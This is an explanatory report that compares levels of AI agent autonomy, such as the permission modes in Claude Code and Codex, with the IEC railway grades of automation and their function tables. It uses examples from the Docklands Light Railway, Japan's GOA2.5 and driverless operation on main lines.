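# Defining levels of AI agent autonomy using graded rail automation standards

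## What do the terms agent, automation level and function allocation mean?

Levels of autonomy rank AI agents by how much they do without a person. Railways rank trains in a similar way, using grades of automation based on a list of the functions involved in running a train and who or what performs each one. The two rankings share much of their vocabulary, and two everyday machines show why it needs some care.

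Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway have no driver's cabs because they normally run automatically, according to UKTram. Every train still carries a member of staff, according to *More accessible journeys for DLR customers* by Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. The Register's *Docklands train runs off without operator* (2007) describes this attendant's job as operating the doors, checking tickets and sorting out problems. One attendant quoted in FitzGerald's *Things you only know if you’re a DLR operator* (2019) also drives the train by hand when it breaks down. The official job title is Passenger Service Agent, but "attendant" avoids confusion with AI agents.

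In Manual mode, Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, reads a project's files freely but waits for a person's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Since August 2026, new sessions on several paid plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model, a classifier, reviews the actions instead, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A person becomes involved again if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

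It is hard to say whether the train or the coding agent is more automated, because "automated" can mean several things. The train brakes without anyone's approval, but somebody is aboard for the whole journey. The coding agent may have nobody at the desk and still be unable to run a single command.

### Agent, autonomy, capability, permission

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, in which agents act with limited external control. All three definitions include independence,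 which makes it hard to grade autonomy. A system that asked before every step would hardly count as an agent, so the bottom of the scale would be empty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) avoids this problem by defining an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

Adding a goal to that test gives a workable definition. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on the world or on other software. This excludes a chatbot that only writes answers and a filter that sorts one email at a time. The definition doesn't specify how often a person steps in.

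Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person deciding, approving or watching. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it almost the same way, as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user, but that user can be another AI system. A coding agent that takes orders from a second agent and checks with it at every step therefore has little autonomy by the paper's definition, but a great deal if only people count. Counting only people suits a comparison with trains, where what matters is what the staff do. It also means that Claude Code gains autonomy when the classifier takes over checking commands from the person.

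Deciding, approving and watching can also change in different directions. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, when Manual was still the default, newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners, so they seem to have watched more while approving less. Whether the agent had more autonomy with them depends on whether one counts approving or watching. This is a reason to take seriously the view in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that autonomy has several dimensions.

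Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone allows it to. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to get a signature first. In their scheme, capability is the upper limit on what reviewers can authorise. Reviewers first assess what the agent can do, then decide how much of that to allow, given what could go wrong and whether anyone could undo it. A weaker system may have more freedom than a stronger one if its task is narrow enough. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision.

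There is some evidence that capability alone does not determine how autonomously an agent works in practice. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across new model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected jumps if capability alone explained it. Its researchers concluded that people were giving the models less latitude than the models could handle. They acknowledge that working time is a crude measure of autonomy, because a more capable model may finish the same job sooner.

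Permission is what a system may do and what it must ask about first. In Claude Code, for example, the user sets permissions by choosing a mode. In Manual mode, the model may only read without asking. A mode for accepting edits also lets it change files and run common file commands, and a bypass mode allows almost everything. Switching modes during a session changes what the model may do, but not what it is able to do. The user can't switch modes by asking the model in the chat, because the setting is outside the conversation.

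The documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describes two layers of control. A sandbox fixes what Codex can do "technically" (where it can write, whether it can reach the network), and an approval policy fixes when it must ask. In the terms used so far, the sandbox is a permission that a machine enforces, and the approval policy is a permission that involves a person. The documentation is slightly confusing because it makes the sandbox sound like a matter of capability. A model that knows how to send a file over the network keeps that skill inside a sandbox, but the operating system stops the command.

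The people around a system can also have permissions that don't match their capabilities. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that a critic may find a problem but have no authority to stop the work. Trifonov and Levit (2026), in *The generative paradox*, describe the reverse case, in which someone has the formal authority to override a system but lacks the competence to know when to use it.

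### A number for the system or an entry for each function

A function is a piece of work that somebody or something must do for the whole task to succeed, such as closing the doors of a train. Engineers use "function allocation" to mean the process of assigning these functions. The international ergonomics standard ISO 6385, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Allocation of Functions*, describes it as deciding whether people, equipment or software will carry out each function. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025) reports that guidance for reviewing American nuclear plants refers to responsibility for functions, which staff and automation may share. The term can also mean the result of the process, a statement of who or what performs each function of a task, and this sense is more useful for comparing systems. A function table presents this allocation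 with functions as rows and the responsible party in each cell.

*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says that designers traditionally start by asking whether the whole system must be automatic and whether it can be. The answer to both questions is yes in very few situations, so most tasks have a mixed allocation, in which people and machines share the work.

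An automation level is a single step on a ranked scale that describes the system as a whole. Feng and colleagues define five levels, from the user as operator to the user as observer, and rail also has five grades, from GOA0 to GOA4. The simplest scale is a proportion. The entry *degree of automation* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term as the weighted share of a system's functions that are automatic.

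A simple example shows what information such a number leaves out. Suppose updating a website takes three equally weighted functions: writing the change, testing it and releasing it to the public.

| Function | Allocation A | Allocation B |
|---|---|---|
| Write the change | Software | Person |
| Test the change | Software | Software |
| Release the change | Person | Software |
| Degree of automation | 2/3 | 2/3 |

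Both arrangements score two thirds, so the score doesn't show whether a person can stop an error before it reaches the public. In A, a person can still hold back a bad change that the software wrote and wrongly passed. In B, the person can't intervene once the change is written, so a mistake that the tests miss reaches the public.

Some allocations share a score because there are more allocations than scores. With three functions and two parties, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible allocations but only four possible scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1). With *n* functions, there are 2ⁿ allocations and *n* + 1 scores.

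Unequal weights can separate the two arrangements but still give other allocations the same score. If writing has a weight of 3, testing 2 and releasing 1, A scores (3 + 2)/6, or 5/6, and B scores (2 + 1)/6, or 1/2. But B then has the same score as its opposite, in which software writes the change and a person tests and releases it. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 would give all eight allocations different scores, but a reader would still need the table to tell which allocation each score represents.

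A ranked scale can avoid this problem only if real systems all automate functions in the same order. Suppose every organisation automated testing first, then writing, then releasing. The scale would have four levels, each with one allocation, so "level 2" would always mean A, and B would have no level. How much a level leaves out therefore depends on how many real systems depart from the shared order, which can only be determined by examining them.

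Levels still have a practical advantage. A company can require a review before anything above level 3 goes live, but to make a similar rule with tables, it would first have to decide which tables count as worse. Zheng and colleagues keep to a few levels for much the same reason, since lawyers and risk staff have to apply them as well as engineers. What a table shows also depends on how finely its rows divide the work. "Run a command" looks like one function, but in Claude Code's Manual mode the model proposes the command, the person approves it and the computer runs it. A table with one row for all three steps would hide the division of work that distinguishes the mode.

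### Legitimacy and performance

A function table shows that the Docklands attendant closes the doors, but not why a person does it. One kind of reason is performance, meaning that the job goes better or more safely with the person there. Another is legitimacy, meaning that the people affected, the law or the public accept the arrangement as rightful. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) quotes the psychologist Tom Tyler on legitimacy. He speaks of a framework in which people see something as "right and proper".

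The legal scholars Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that regulators may have in mind when they require a person in an automated decision. Some, such as correcting errors and taking over in a breakdown, are clearly about performance. Several others are not, and the scholars observe that a regulator may want a person involved even if the decision is somewhat less accurate or slower. A rough test is whether the reason for requiring a person would remain if the machine did that person's work equally well. If it would, the reason rests on legitimacy rather than performance, and it can take four forms.

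A legal requirement exists when a statute, a licence condition or a court settlement obliges an operator to have a person involved. It applies whether or not the person improves performance, though improving performance may be the reason for it, as it was in Michigan. The state's unemployment agency there used software to accuse claimants of fraud. An audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong when the software acted alone and 44% were wrong when a human reviewed them. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

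In a negotiated agreement, an employer promises its workforce, usually through a union, to keep certain posts. Crootof and colleagues call the role of a person whose presence protects a job a "warm body" role, and note that how well the person contributes to the result is then largely unimportant. They also note that people may be harmed, since keeping human truck drivers could lead to more accidents than using automated trucks. A post protected by an agreement can still be useful.

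Public acceptance means whether passengers, customers or citizens will tolerate the arrangement. It can depend on a person's presence even when that person changes no outcome. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But it mattered far more to them whether the data had been gathered for that particular decision or collected by a third party.

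The last form is having a person who is legally or morally accountable when things go wrong. Crootof and colleagues think this is fair if the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, the person becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for events that he or she could not have changed. An organisation can hold an employee accountable for a result even if the employee does nothing to improve it.

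One person often serves several of these purposes at once. An attendant who drives a broken-down train contributes to performance, but might also be there because of a rule, an agreement or nervous passengers. The person who clicks "approve" for a coding agent might be there to catch bad commands, or so that someone is responsible for the decision. If the agent improves, only the first reason weakens.

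Would a function table describe AI agents better than the levels now in use? And what can we learn from railways that keep staff on trains for reasons unrelated to the trains' capabilities?

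## How do the rail grades divide the work of running a train?

The rail grades come from two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards, both with the main title *Railway applications*. IEC 62267 (2009) covers the safety of driverless urban trains, and IEC 62290-1 (2025) covers the systems that control and manage urban trains. IEC 62290-1 defines a grade of automation as the level "resulting from sharing responsibility" for the basic functions of train operation between staff and system. The grade can therefore be read from a table showing who or what is responsible for each function.

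The table in IEC 62267 lists twelve functions in six groups. An X means operations staff are responsible for the function, and an S means a technical system carries it out.

| Group | Function | GOA0 On-sight | GOA1 Non-automated | GOA2 Semi-automated | GOA3 Driverless | GOA4 Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe movement | Ensure a safe route | X (system controls points) | S | S | S | S |
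| | Keep trains apart | X | S | S | S | S |
| | Ensure safe speed | X | X (system partly supervises) | S | S | S |
| Driving | Control acceleration and braking | X | X | S | S | S |
| Track ahead | Prevent collisions with obstacles | X | X | X | S | S |
| | Prevent collisions with people | X | X | X | S | S |
| Passenger transfer | Control the doors | X | X | X | X or S | S |
| | Protect people from the gaps beside the platform and between carriages | X | X | X | X or S | S |
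| | Check that it is safe to start | X | X | X | X or S | S |
| Operating the train | Put the train into or out of operation | X | X | X | X | S |
| | Supervise the train's condition | X | X | X | X | S |
| Emergencies | Detect and manage emergencies | X | X | X | X | S and/or control centre staff |

The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail safety regulator, reproduces this table with one difference, an X for acceleration and braking at GOA2. This is almost certainly a copying error. The original has an S there, and so does SIST's *Railway applications* (2010), the Slovenian standards institute's edition of the same standard. SIST's *Railway applications* (2014), the institute's edition of the previous version of IEC 62290-1, also assigns the function to the system and describes acceleration and braking at GOA2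 as automated. An X would also make little sense, because people would then be driving "semi-automated" trains by hand, and GOA1 and GOA2 would differ only in who or what ensures a safe speed.

### What changes at each grade

At GOA0, the driver operates the train by sight, slowly enough to stop before reaching any obstacle on the track. No system has to supervise the driver, though a system may control the points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another.

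At GOA1 the system takes over the jobs of ensuring a safe route and keeping trains apart. Railways do part of this with interlocking, which makes it physically impossible to put points and signals in unsafe positions. The driver still accelerates and brakes, following signals beside the track or in the cab. The driver also remains responsible for speed, but the system partly supervises it, either at particular places or continuously.

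At GOA2, the system also takes over keeping the train at a safe speed and controlling its acceleration and braking. The driver no longer does most of what people would call driving, but stays in the front cab to watch the track and stop the train if there is a hazard. Staff are still responsible for the doors and for leaving the station safely.

At GOA3 the system becomes responsible for preventing collisions with obstacles and people. A driver no longer has to stay at the front of the train to watch the track, so the remaining member of staff can walk through the carriages, as attendants do on the Docklands Light Railway. The Office of Rail and Road says that line nominally matches GOA3. Either staff or the system can handle three functions related to doors and departure. Staff still put the train into and out of operation, supervise its condition and deal with emergencies.

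At GOA4 the system takes on all the remaining functions, although control centre staff may share or hold the emergency function. That function includes diagnosing faults, detecting fire, smoke and derailments, answering passengers' calls and evacuating the train.

The number of S entries is 0 at GOA0, 2 at GOA1, 4 at GOA2, between 6 and 9 at GOA3, and 11 or 12 at GOA4.

### Responsibility and the work itself

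According to a note under the table, an X function "may be realised by technical system". An X therefore means that staff are responsible for the function, even if a technical system performs it.

For example, *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023) allows railways to have doors that open and close automatically at every grade from GOA1 upwards. The ERTMS Users Group (EUG), which represents European railways, wrote this specification for automatic driving on all kinds of railway, including main lines, and the European Union Agency for Railways published it. When a machine closes the doors on a GOA2 train, the entry in the table is still X because staff are responsible for the result.

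An S means that a technical system performs the function, but it doesn't establish who is responsible for a failure. Under IEC 62290-1, the transport authority is responsible for the safe and orderly operation of the whole system at every grade. An X, by contrast, shows who is responsible for a function rather than what performs it, so the X entries only partly show how a driver spends a shift.

The grades are also minimums. In the 2014 text that SIST reproduces, the system must perform the functions the table assigns to it at a given grade, and may perform others. A railway can add automatic doors or fire detection to a GOA2 line without changing its grade.

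This helps to explain why, at GOA3, IEC 62267 allows X or S for the three door and departure functions, whereas the 2014 version of IEC 62290-1 allows only X. Both would permit a GOA3 train with automatic doors, but only IEC 62267 lets a railway relieve its staff of responsibility for those doors and still call the line GOA3. None of the significant technical changes listed in the third edition concerns the grades.

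The table is also vague about which staff are involved. IEC 62290-1 counts train drivers, control centre operators and platform supervisors all as operations staff, so an X could refer to someone in the cab, on the platform or several miles away. The control centre, from which staff supervise and manage a line or network, appears in only one cell, for emergencies at GOA4. The other eleven functions are simply divided between people and machines. But control centre staff do more than handle emergencies, and IEC 62267 has a separate clause on how they monitor the system and an annex on the control centre's role in safety.

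### Five names for 4,096 possibilities

Twelve functions with two possible holders each can be allocated in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. The five rail grades cover 13 of these, or about 0.3%. GOA0, GOA1 and GOA2 cover one each. GOA3 covers 2³ = 8, because three of its functions can go to either holder. GOA4 covers two, if either the system or the control centre staff can hold the emergency function.

If the table separated staff on the train from staff in the control centre, there would be three possible holders, and the total would rise to 3¹² = 531,441 allocations.

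Most of the 4,096 combinations would be undesirable. In one, the system drives the train while a person is responsible for keeping it away from other trains. In another, the system handles evacuations and staff do everything else. Rail needs only five names because its functions pass from staff to system in a roughly fixed order. In every row of the table, an S at one grade is followed by an S at all higher grades. Anyone who knows that a line is GOA3 therefore knows that the system sets safe routes, keeps trains apart, controls speed and drives.

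The grades seem to follow this order for two reasons. First, a system can't safely drive a train unless something already keeps that train away from others. Second, each of the higher grades changes where a person has to be. In EUG's summary, GOA2 has a driver in the cab, GOA3 has an attendant somewhere on board, and GOA4 has nobody aboard who is competent to operate the train. Smaller changes are often hardly worth naming. If a system could detect fallen trees but not people, for example, the driver would still have to sit at the front and watch.

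The order is only roughly cumulative because GOA3 lets either the system or an attendant do certain tasks. On one GOA3 line, the system might control the doors while an attendant checks that the train can start safely. If another GOA3 line reverses these roles, neither line is more automated than the other.

The grades are also ordered by function, not equipment. Under EUG's requirements, on-board equipment built for GOA4 doesn't have to support the lower grades. A train that meets only the GOA4 requirements can drive itself only on a line equipped for GOA4, even though its system performs every function of a GOA2 system.

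### Protection and operation

Railways separate the system that keeps a train safe from the system that drives it. Automatic train protection enforces speed limits and keeps trains a safe distance apart, whether a person or a machine is driving. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train by controlling acceleration and braking. Because the two systems are separate, a GOA1 train can have automatic protection while a person drives. In the table, protection belongs to the "safe movement" group and operation to the "driving" row.

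Protection starts from a movement authority, which is permission for a train to run as far as a set point. The train must always be going slowly enough to stop before it gets there. Leaving aside reaction time and gradients, a train that brakes at *a* metres per second squared and has *d* metres left can go no faster than √(2*ad*). At 1 m/s² with 200 metres left, the limit is √(2 × 1 × 200) = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. With 50 metres left, it is 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. Real systems use a more cautious calculation, which IEC 62290-1 calls a safe braking model. It allows for a combination of worst-case conditions and failures.

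In EUG's design, operation works within the safe speed limits set by the European Train Control System (ETCS), which provides the protection. Equipment beside the track sends the train a "journey profile", which gives its stops and the times it should keep to, and a "segment profile", which describes the track. The on-board equipment then calculates the speeds that would use the least energy while keeping to the timetable, and controls the motors and brakes to match them.

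IEC 62290-1 illustrates the same distinction with two kinds of control. Accelerating and braking to hold a train near a chosen speed is not safety-related, but applying the emergency brakes when it exceeds a speed limit is. Suppose the limit is 80 km/h and the operation system is holding the train at 75. If a fault makes the train accelerate past the limit, the protection system brakes. Under EUG's requirements, automatic driving also switches off when a safety system applies the emergency brakes. The protection system would also brake if a human driver exceeded the limit.

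On this basis, EUG's document states that "ATO is not a safety critical system" and assigns any safety requirement to another system, such as ETCS. If this division works, an ATO error could make a train late or cause it to miss its stopping point, but shouldn't cause a collision with another train. ATO may drive only where ETCS is guaranteeing safe movement, while ETCS works just as well with a person driving.

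However, enforcing speed and separation doesn't reveal a person on the track or a bag caught in a door. At GOA2 a driver is there to notice both, but at GOA4 other technical systems have to detect them. EUG says its requirements are agreed only for GOA1 and GOA2. It includes those for GOA3 and GOA4 for information while development continues.

More recent work also suggests that failures of automatic train operation need their own safety measures. R2DATO's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from a European rail research project, identifies safety requirements to control hazards that could result from failures in three modules of such a system, including the one for automated driving. The project's safety team didn't know whether anyone had planned the work of adding these requirements to the system's specification. The requirements are a reason to think that operation may affect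 safety at the higher grades. They don't undermine the separation of protection from operation, since a designer could still meet some of them through other systems.

### One station stop at three grades

The table below shows how the work at a single stop changes between GOA2, GOA3 and GOA4. It combines the allocations in IEC 62267 with EUG's requirements for starting a train.

| Step | GOA2 | GOA3 | GOA4 |
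|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the track on the approach | Driver | System | System |
| Brake and stop at the platform | System | System | System |
| Take responsibility for the doors | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Check that it is safe to start | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Give the command to start | Driver | Attendant or trackside system | Automatic |

Much of a station stop is the same at all three grades. The protection system limits the train's speed while the operation system brakes for the platform. At certain stations, a train that stops slightly too early or too late moves into position with its doors locked. A train may not leave until its scheduled time at the platform is over, its doors are closed and locked, and it is under no instruction to stay.

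Suppose that a passenger's bag gets caught as the doors close.

At GOA2, automatic driving switches off when the train stops. A display in the cab shows the driver whether the doors are automatic or manual, which side to open if they are manual, and how much time is left. Staff have to make sure the doors are clear, even if a machine closes them. Automatic driving then resumes only when the driver commands it.

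At GOA3, nobody has to be in the cab. If the railway leaves the doors to staff, the attendant deals with the bag and closes the doors, and then either the attendant or the trackside equipment can give the command to start. If the railway assigns the door functions to the system (S), the system has to detect the bag, and the attendant may be at the other end of the train.

At GOA4, all of this has to happen without staff on board. Under the Office of Rail and Road's guidance, the doors may open only when the train has stopped in the right place with its brakes on. If something blocks them as they close, they must stop and open again. After a set number of failed attempts, an alarm alerts the controllers, and the doors stay open until an authorised person resets them. Before allowing the train to move, that person must record the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue.

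After the doors close, the system must confirm that no emergency alarms are active and no obstacles are on the track ahead. It must also check the gap between the train and the platform, or between the train and any platform barriers. The train then starts automatically. If a detector finds an obstacle while any part of the train is still at the platform, the train makes an emergency stop and an alarm sounds in the control room.

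At GOA4, a person may still make decisions about the doors, even though the table entry is only S. The S covers normal operation and omits the control centre's role in handling exceptions.

A train can also change grade during a journey, for example when it reaches a section of line where a higher grade isn't available. EUG requires whoever is taking on the extra responsibilities to acknowledge the change before a moving train switches to a lower grade. If no one responds within a set time, the train brakes until someone acknowledges the change or the train stops.

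### What the transport authority has to decide

Neither standard specifies which grade a railway should choose. Under IEC 62290-1, the transport authority decides how to apply the standard, taking into account local needs, rules and safety cultures. It also chooses which optional functions to include, and can agree with its supplier to add others. A companion standard, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), or IEC 62290-2, breaks the work down in much more detail. For example, washing the train is now a separate function. A new annex summarises which functions are mandatory and which are optional at each grade.

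The largest task left to the authority is deciding how safe each function has to be. An S in the table doesn't specify how reliable the system must be, so the railway needs a risk analysis of its own line to determine that. IEC 62290-1 warns that it uses terms such as "safe station departure" without any hazard analysis behind them.

IEC 62267 goes further by listing hazardous situations and possible safeguards for trains at GOA3 and GOA4. It describes the list of hazards as a minimum, but doesn't require a safeguard against every one, because the risk may be tolerable without one. The railway authority decides which risks are tolerable, in agreement with the safety regulator. It may have to follow national rules, such as Germany's tramway regulations, or a principle, such as Britain's of making risks as low as reasonably practicable.

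Two lines can therefore have the same S for different reasons. To prevent collisions with people at stations, one railway might enclose its platforms with barriers, while another might leave them open and install equipment that detects anyone on the track. IEC 62267 has requirements for both. The standard does not cover main lines, airport shuttles or cable-driven systems unless the transport authority requires it, nor does it cover driverless systems designed before it took effect. The grades are used more widely. ERA's *Grade of Automation* (2023), a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, adapts the IEC definition to main lines by removing the words about urban transport.

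British law requires any railway planning GOA2 or above to carry out a full risk assessment. The Office of Rail and Road wants the assessment to consider how far a driver, an attendant or the system alone will fulfil each function in the table. Where a technical system replaces a person, the regulator expects safety to be at least as good as before. The table doesn't show how well the person was doing the job, so the railway has to establish that itself.

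## What do the rail grades leave out?

Japan has added a grade, GOA2.5, between GOA2 and GOA3. A crew member without a driver's licence sits in the front cab and can stop the train but can't drive it. Neither the IEC standard nor its Japanese counterpart defines this grade, according to *鉄道における自動運転技術検討会のとりまとめ* (2022), the findings of a study group at Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). The ministry was concerned that railways, especially rural ones, were struggling to recruit and train drivers.

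The crew member has two duties on every GOA2.5 train. The others depend on what the train's equipment can do.

| Function | When the crew member performs it |
|---|---|
| Stop the train on seeing something wrong ahead | Always |
| Guide passengers off the train in an emergency | Always |
| Stop the train after a strange noise, unusual shaking or a fault warning | Depends on the equipment |
| Stop the train at a special hazard signal | Depends on the equipment |
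| Check the departure time | Depends on the equipment |
| Open and close the doors | Depends on the equipment |
| Check that it is safe to leave | Depends on the equipment |
| Enter the information the system needs to start | Depends on the equipment |

The IEC table has no way to show the role of the GOA2.5 crew member. *Introduction of Automatic Train Operation system in JAPAN* (Hiraguri and Fujita, 2022), a presentation from Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, lists a "driver" as watching the track at GOA2 and "staff" as watching it at GOA2.5. The IEC table puts an X for both. If the GOA2.5 crew member also handles the doors and departure, the train has the same entries as a GOA2 train.

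The missing licence matters most when something goes wrong. A GOA2 driver can take over and drive by hand. If a GOA2.5 train makes an emergency stop in a tunnel or on a bridge, where evacuation might be slow, the crew member can only enter a controller's instruction, and the automatic system then moves the train to a better place.

JR Kyushu began GOA2.5 service on the Kashii Line in Fukuoka in March 2024, according to MLIT's *日本鉄道賞表彰選考委員会による特別賞*, a national railway award citation. Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu to Expand Driverless Train Operations* reports that the company plans to extend the service to parts of two main lines by late 2027, at a cost of about ¥3 billion.

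### Closed lines and open lines

The grades don't record whether a line has level crossings. The Kashii Line has 46, according to Fukuoka Now. A line in a sealed tunnel and a line through open country could both be graded GOA4, although nearly all the successes so far have been on closed lines.

According to an interim report from MLIT, engineers designed Japan's driverless lines for automation from the start. The lines have no level crossings, and screens at the stations separate passengers from the track. The trains run on rubber tyres at moderate speeds, which makes it easier to stop them in the right place. Stations are close together, and a walkway along the track lets staff reach a broken-down train. Ordinary lines, by contrast, have always relied on a driver.

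Automating an ordinary line therefore requires a substitute for each of these features. Hiraguri and Fujita suggest barriers and equipment that detects intruders in place of a fully separate track. They suggest replacing the walkway with a system that avoids stopping where evacuation would be difficult.

How much the system has to do also depends on speed. MLIT's study group considered GOA3 and GOA4 on lines with level crossings at top speeds of about 120 km/h and about 40 km/h. The lower speed would let a train stop within the range of its own cameras and sensors. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a train braking at 1 m/s² needs about 62 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 556 metres from 120 km/h, ignoring reaction time. For the faster line, the group's example adds fences, obstacle detectors at the crossings and other equipment to the train's own sensors.

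Seeing that far ahead is difficult for a computer. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) describes a small test with railway signals by researchers at the University of York. British drivers should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, which at 55 metres per second (about 125 mph) means seeing it from 220 to 440 metres away. The researchers filmed green signals from 400 metres and tried to detect them with a vision model and a public set of railway images, but got no valid detections.

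This is weak evidence about what a purpose-built system could do. The image set included low-resolution pictures, and its makers concentrated on obstacles and tracks rather than distant signals. A train can also receive its instructions by radio, without reading signals. But radio can't be used to warn it about a person or a fallen tree unless other equipment has detected them.

Some protection against obstacles, such as drainage, is separate from the train. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) reports interviews with eight people from the British rail industry, recruited through the train drivers' union ASLEF. One, a union safety official, alluded to the derailment at Stonehaven in Scotland, where a train ran over debris. A drain intended to deal with the problem had not met the required standard. Hunter and colleagues thought it impractical for anyone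 to have detected the debris early. If they were right, a better drain would have helped more, and it would hardly have mattered whether the obstacle row had an X (staff) or an S (system).

An unstaffed train also has to detect when it has hit something. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) describes detecting such events and choosing the right response as a remaining challenge for highly automated trains on main lines.

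### Describing the place as well as the train

An operational design domain (ODD) sets out the conditions under which engineers intend an automated system to work. An ODD for a train might specify a fenced track, daylight and speeds of up to 40 km/h. Two GOA4 trains could have very different ODDs.

The York researchers Osborne and Hawkins prefer an operational domain model (ODM) to an operational design domain (ODD). An ODM starts with a place and lists what any system there would have to deal with, instead of describing where a particular system can work. They proposed it in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, partly because people were using "ODD" to mean different things. Their model covers when and for how long a system may operate, any restrictions on it, and the weather, light and objects it may encounter. They combine it with a list of what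 the system can do autonomously and a set of operating scenarios.

Hunter and colleagues illustrate the difference between an ODD and an ODM with rain and darkness. For an ODD, engineers would ask whether the system can operate in rain, in the dark, and in both at once. An ODM would list rain and darkness as two things the system must handle. Ten conditions that may each be present or absent give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but an ODM would need only ten entries to cover them.

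Conditions may be more dangerous together than separately. A camera might work in rain and in darkness but be dazzled by lights reflecting off wet rails at night. Osborne and Hawkins look for dangerous combinations in a later safety analysis, which they also use to decide where the model needs more detail. For example, engineers might start with "moisture" and later find out whether the danger is a slippery surface or a wet lens.

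In practice, the two terms overlap. In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) call an ODD an "ODM". Their more distinctive proposal, in the *Milestone Determination* paper, is to describe each route separately, since its tracks and stations rarely change. Human drivers also qualify for each route separately. The interviewees said that learning a new route takes several weeks, sometimes months, and ends with an exam.

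### What "fully autonomous operation" subdivides

At GOA4 almost every entry is an S, but an S can refer to equipment on the train, beside the track or in the control centre. Li's *Discussion on the Development Direction of Urban Rail Transit Signaling Systems* describes two ways to give a train its route. Normally, the control system instructs trackside equipment, which reserves the track and tells the train how far and how fast it may go. Alternatively, the control system instructs the train, which requests the track for itself. The entry for ensuring a safe route is S in both cases, although the train does more in the second.

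Tang Tao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, proposed a classification that takes more account of what the train does. Hunter and colleagues (2024) cite a talk he gave in January 2022 and call the scheme "fully autonomous operation" (FAO). It divides GOA3 and GOA4 into three subcategories, based on which parts of the "dynamic driving task" the train can perform and under what conditions. "Dynamic driving task" is a term from a standard for automated road vehicles. It means the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and responding to hazards, but not planning the trip.

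Under such a scheme, a GOA4 train that can drive itself only on a closed line could rank differently from one that can also detect hazards on an open line. The scheme has much less standing than the IEC grades, which the *Milestone Determination* paper describes as the agreed classification for rail.

The abbreviation FAO is also confusing, because in China it usually stands for "fully automatic operation". The Chinese Ministry of Transport's trial rules for urban lines, *城市轨道交通全自动运行系统运营技术和管理规范（试行）*, define this as a system that runs a train without crew intervention in normal conditions. The definition doesn't cover how much the train can do by itself in abnormal conditions.

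The China Association of Metros does separate the two. Li explains that it sorts train control systems into five types, CMTCS0 to CMTCS4. CMTCS2 provides fully automatic operation, and CMTCS3 adds the ability to keep running autonomously when part of the system has failed. Trains don't need this ability while everything is working, and Li thinks many lines with fewer passengers can do without it. Trains that do have it need obstacle detection that meets safety requirements.

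### When responsibility changes during a journey

Faults also change who performs a function. MLIT's study group described what could happen after an emergency stop on a GOA3 or GOA4 line.

| Condition of the train | What happens next |
|---|---|
| It can still drive automatically | A controller restarts it |
| It can only run under manual control | The railway sends a driver |
| It can't run | Passengers get off, with guidance |

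At GOA4, the driver listed in the second row isn't on the train when it fails, so the railway has to send one. *Fault Softening Technology for Metro Fully Automatic Operation System* says that reaching a train stranded between stations is difficult and slow. It proposes keeping some automatic functions working in degraded mode so that fewer trains get stuck there.

A GOA4 train may run in several modes. *Security modeling of driving mode switching in GoA4 level automatic operation system* (Xie and Wang, 2022) models switches from fully automatic mode to a "creep" mode and to a restricted mode under remote supervision. Xie and Wang used timed automata, which are mathematical models of a system's possible states and the time limits on moving between them, to check that the switches met safety and timing requirements. The IEC table has a single GOA4 column for all these modes.

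A person can also drive the train remotely. *Remote control desk in Industry 4.0 for train driver* (Michel, Richard and Berdal, 2024) describes a French project with three uses for this: moving empty trains between a station and a depot, moving them within the depot, and recovering a GOA4 train, which may have passengers on board, after its automatic driving has failed.

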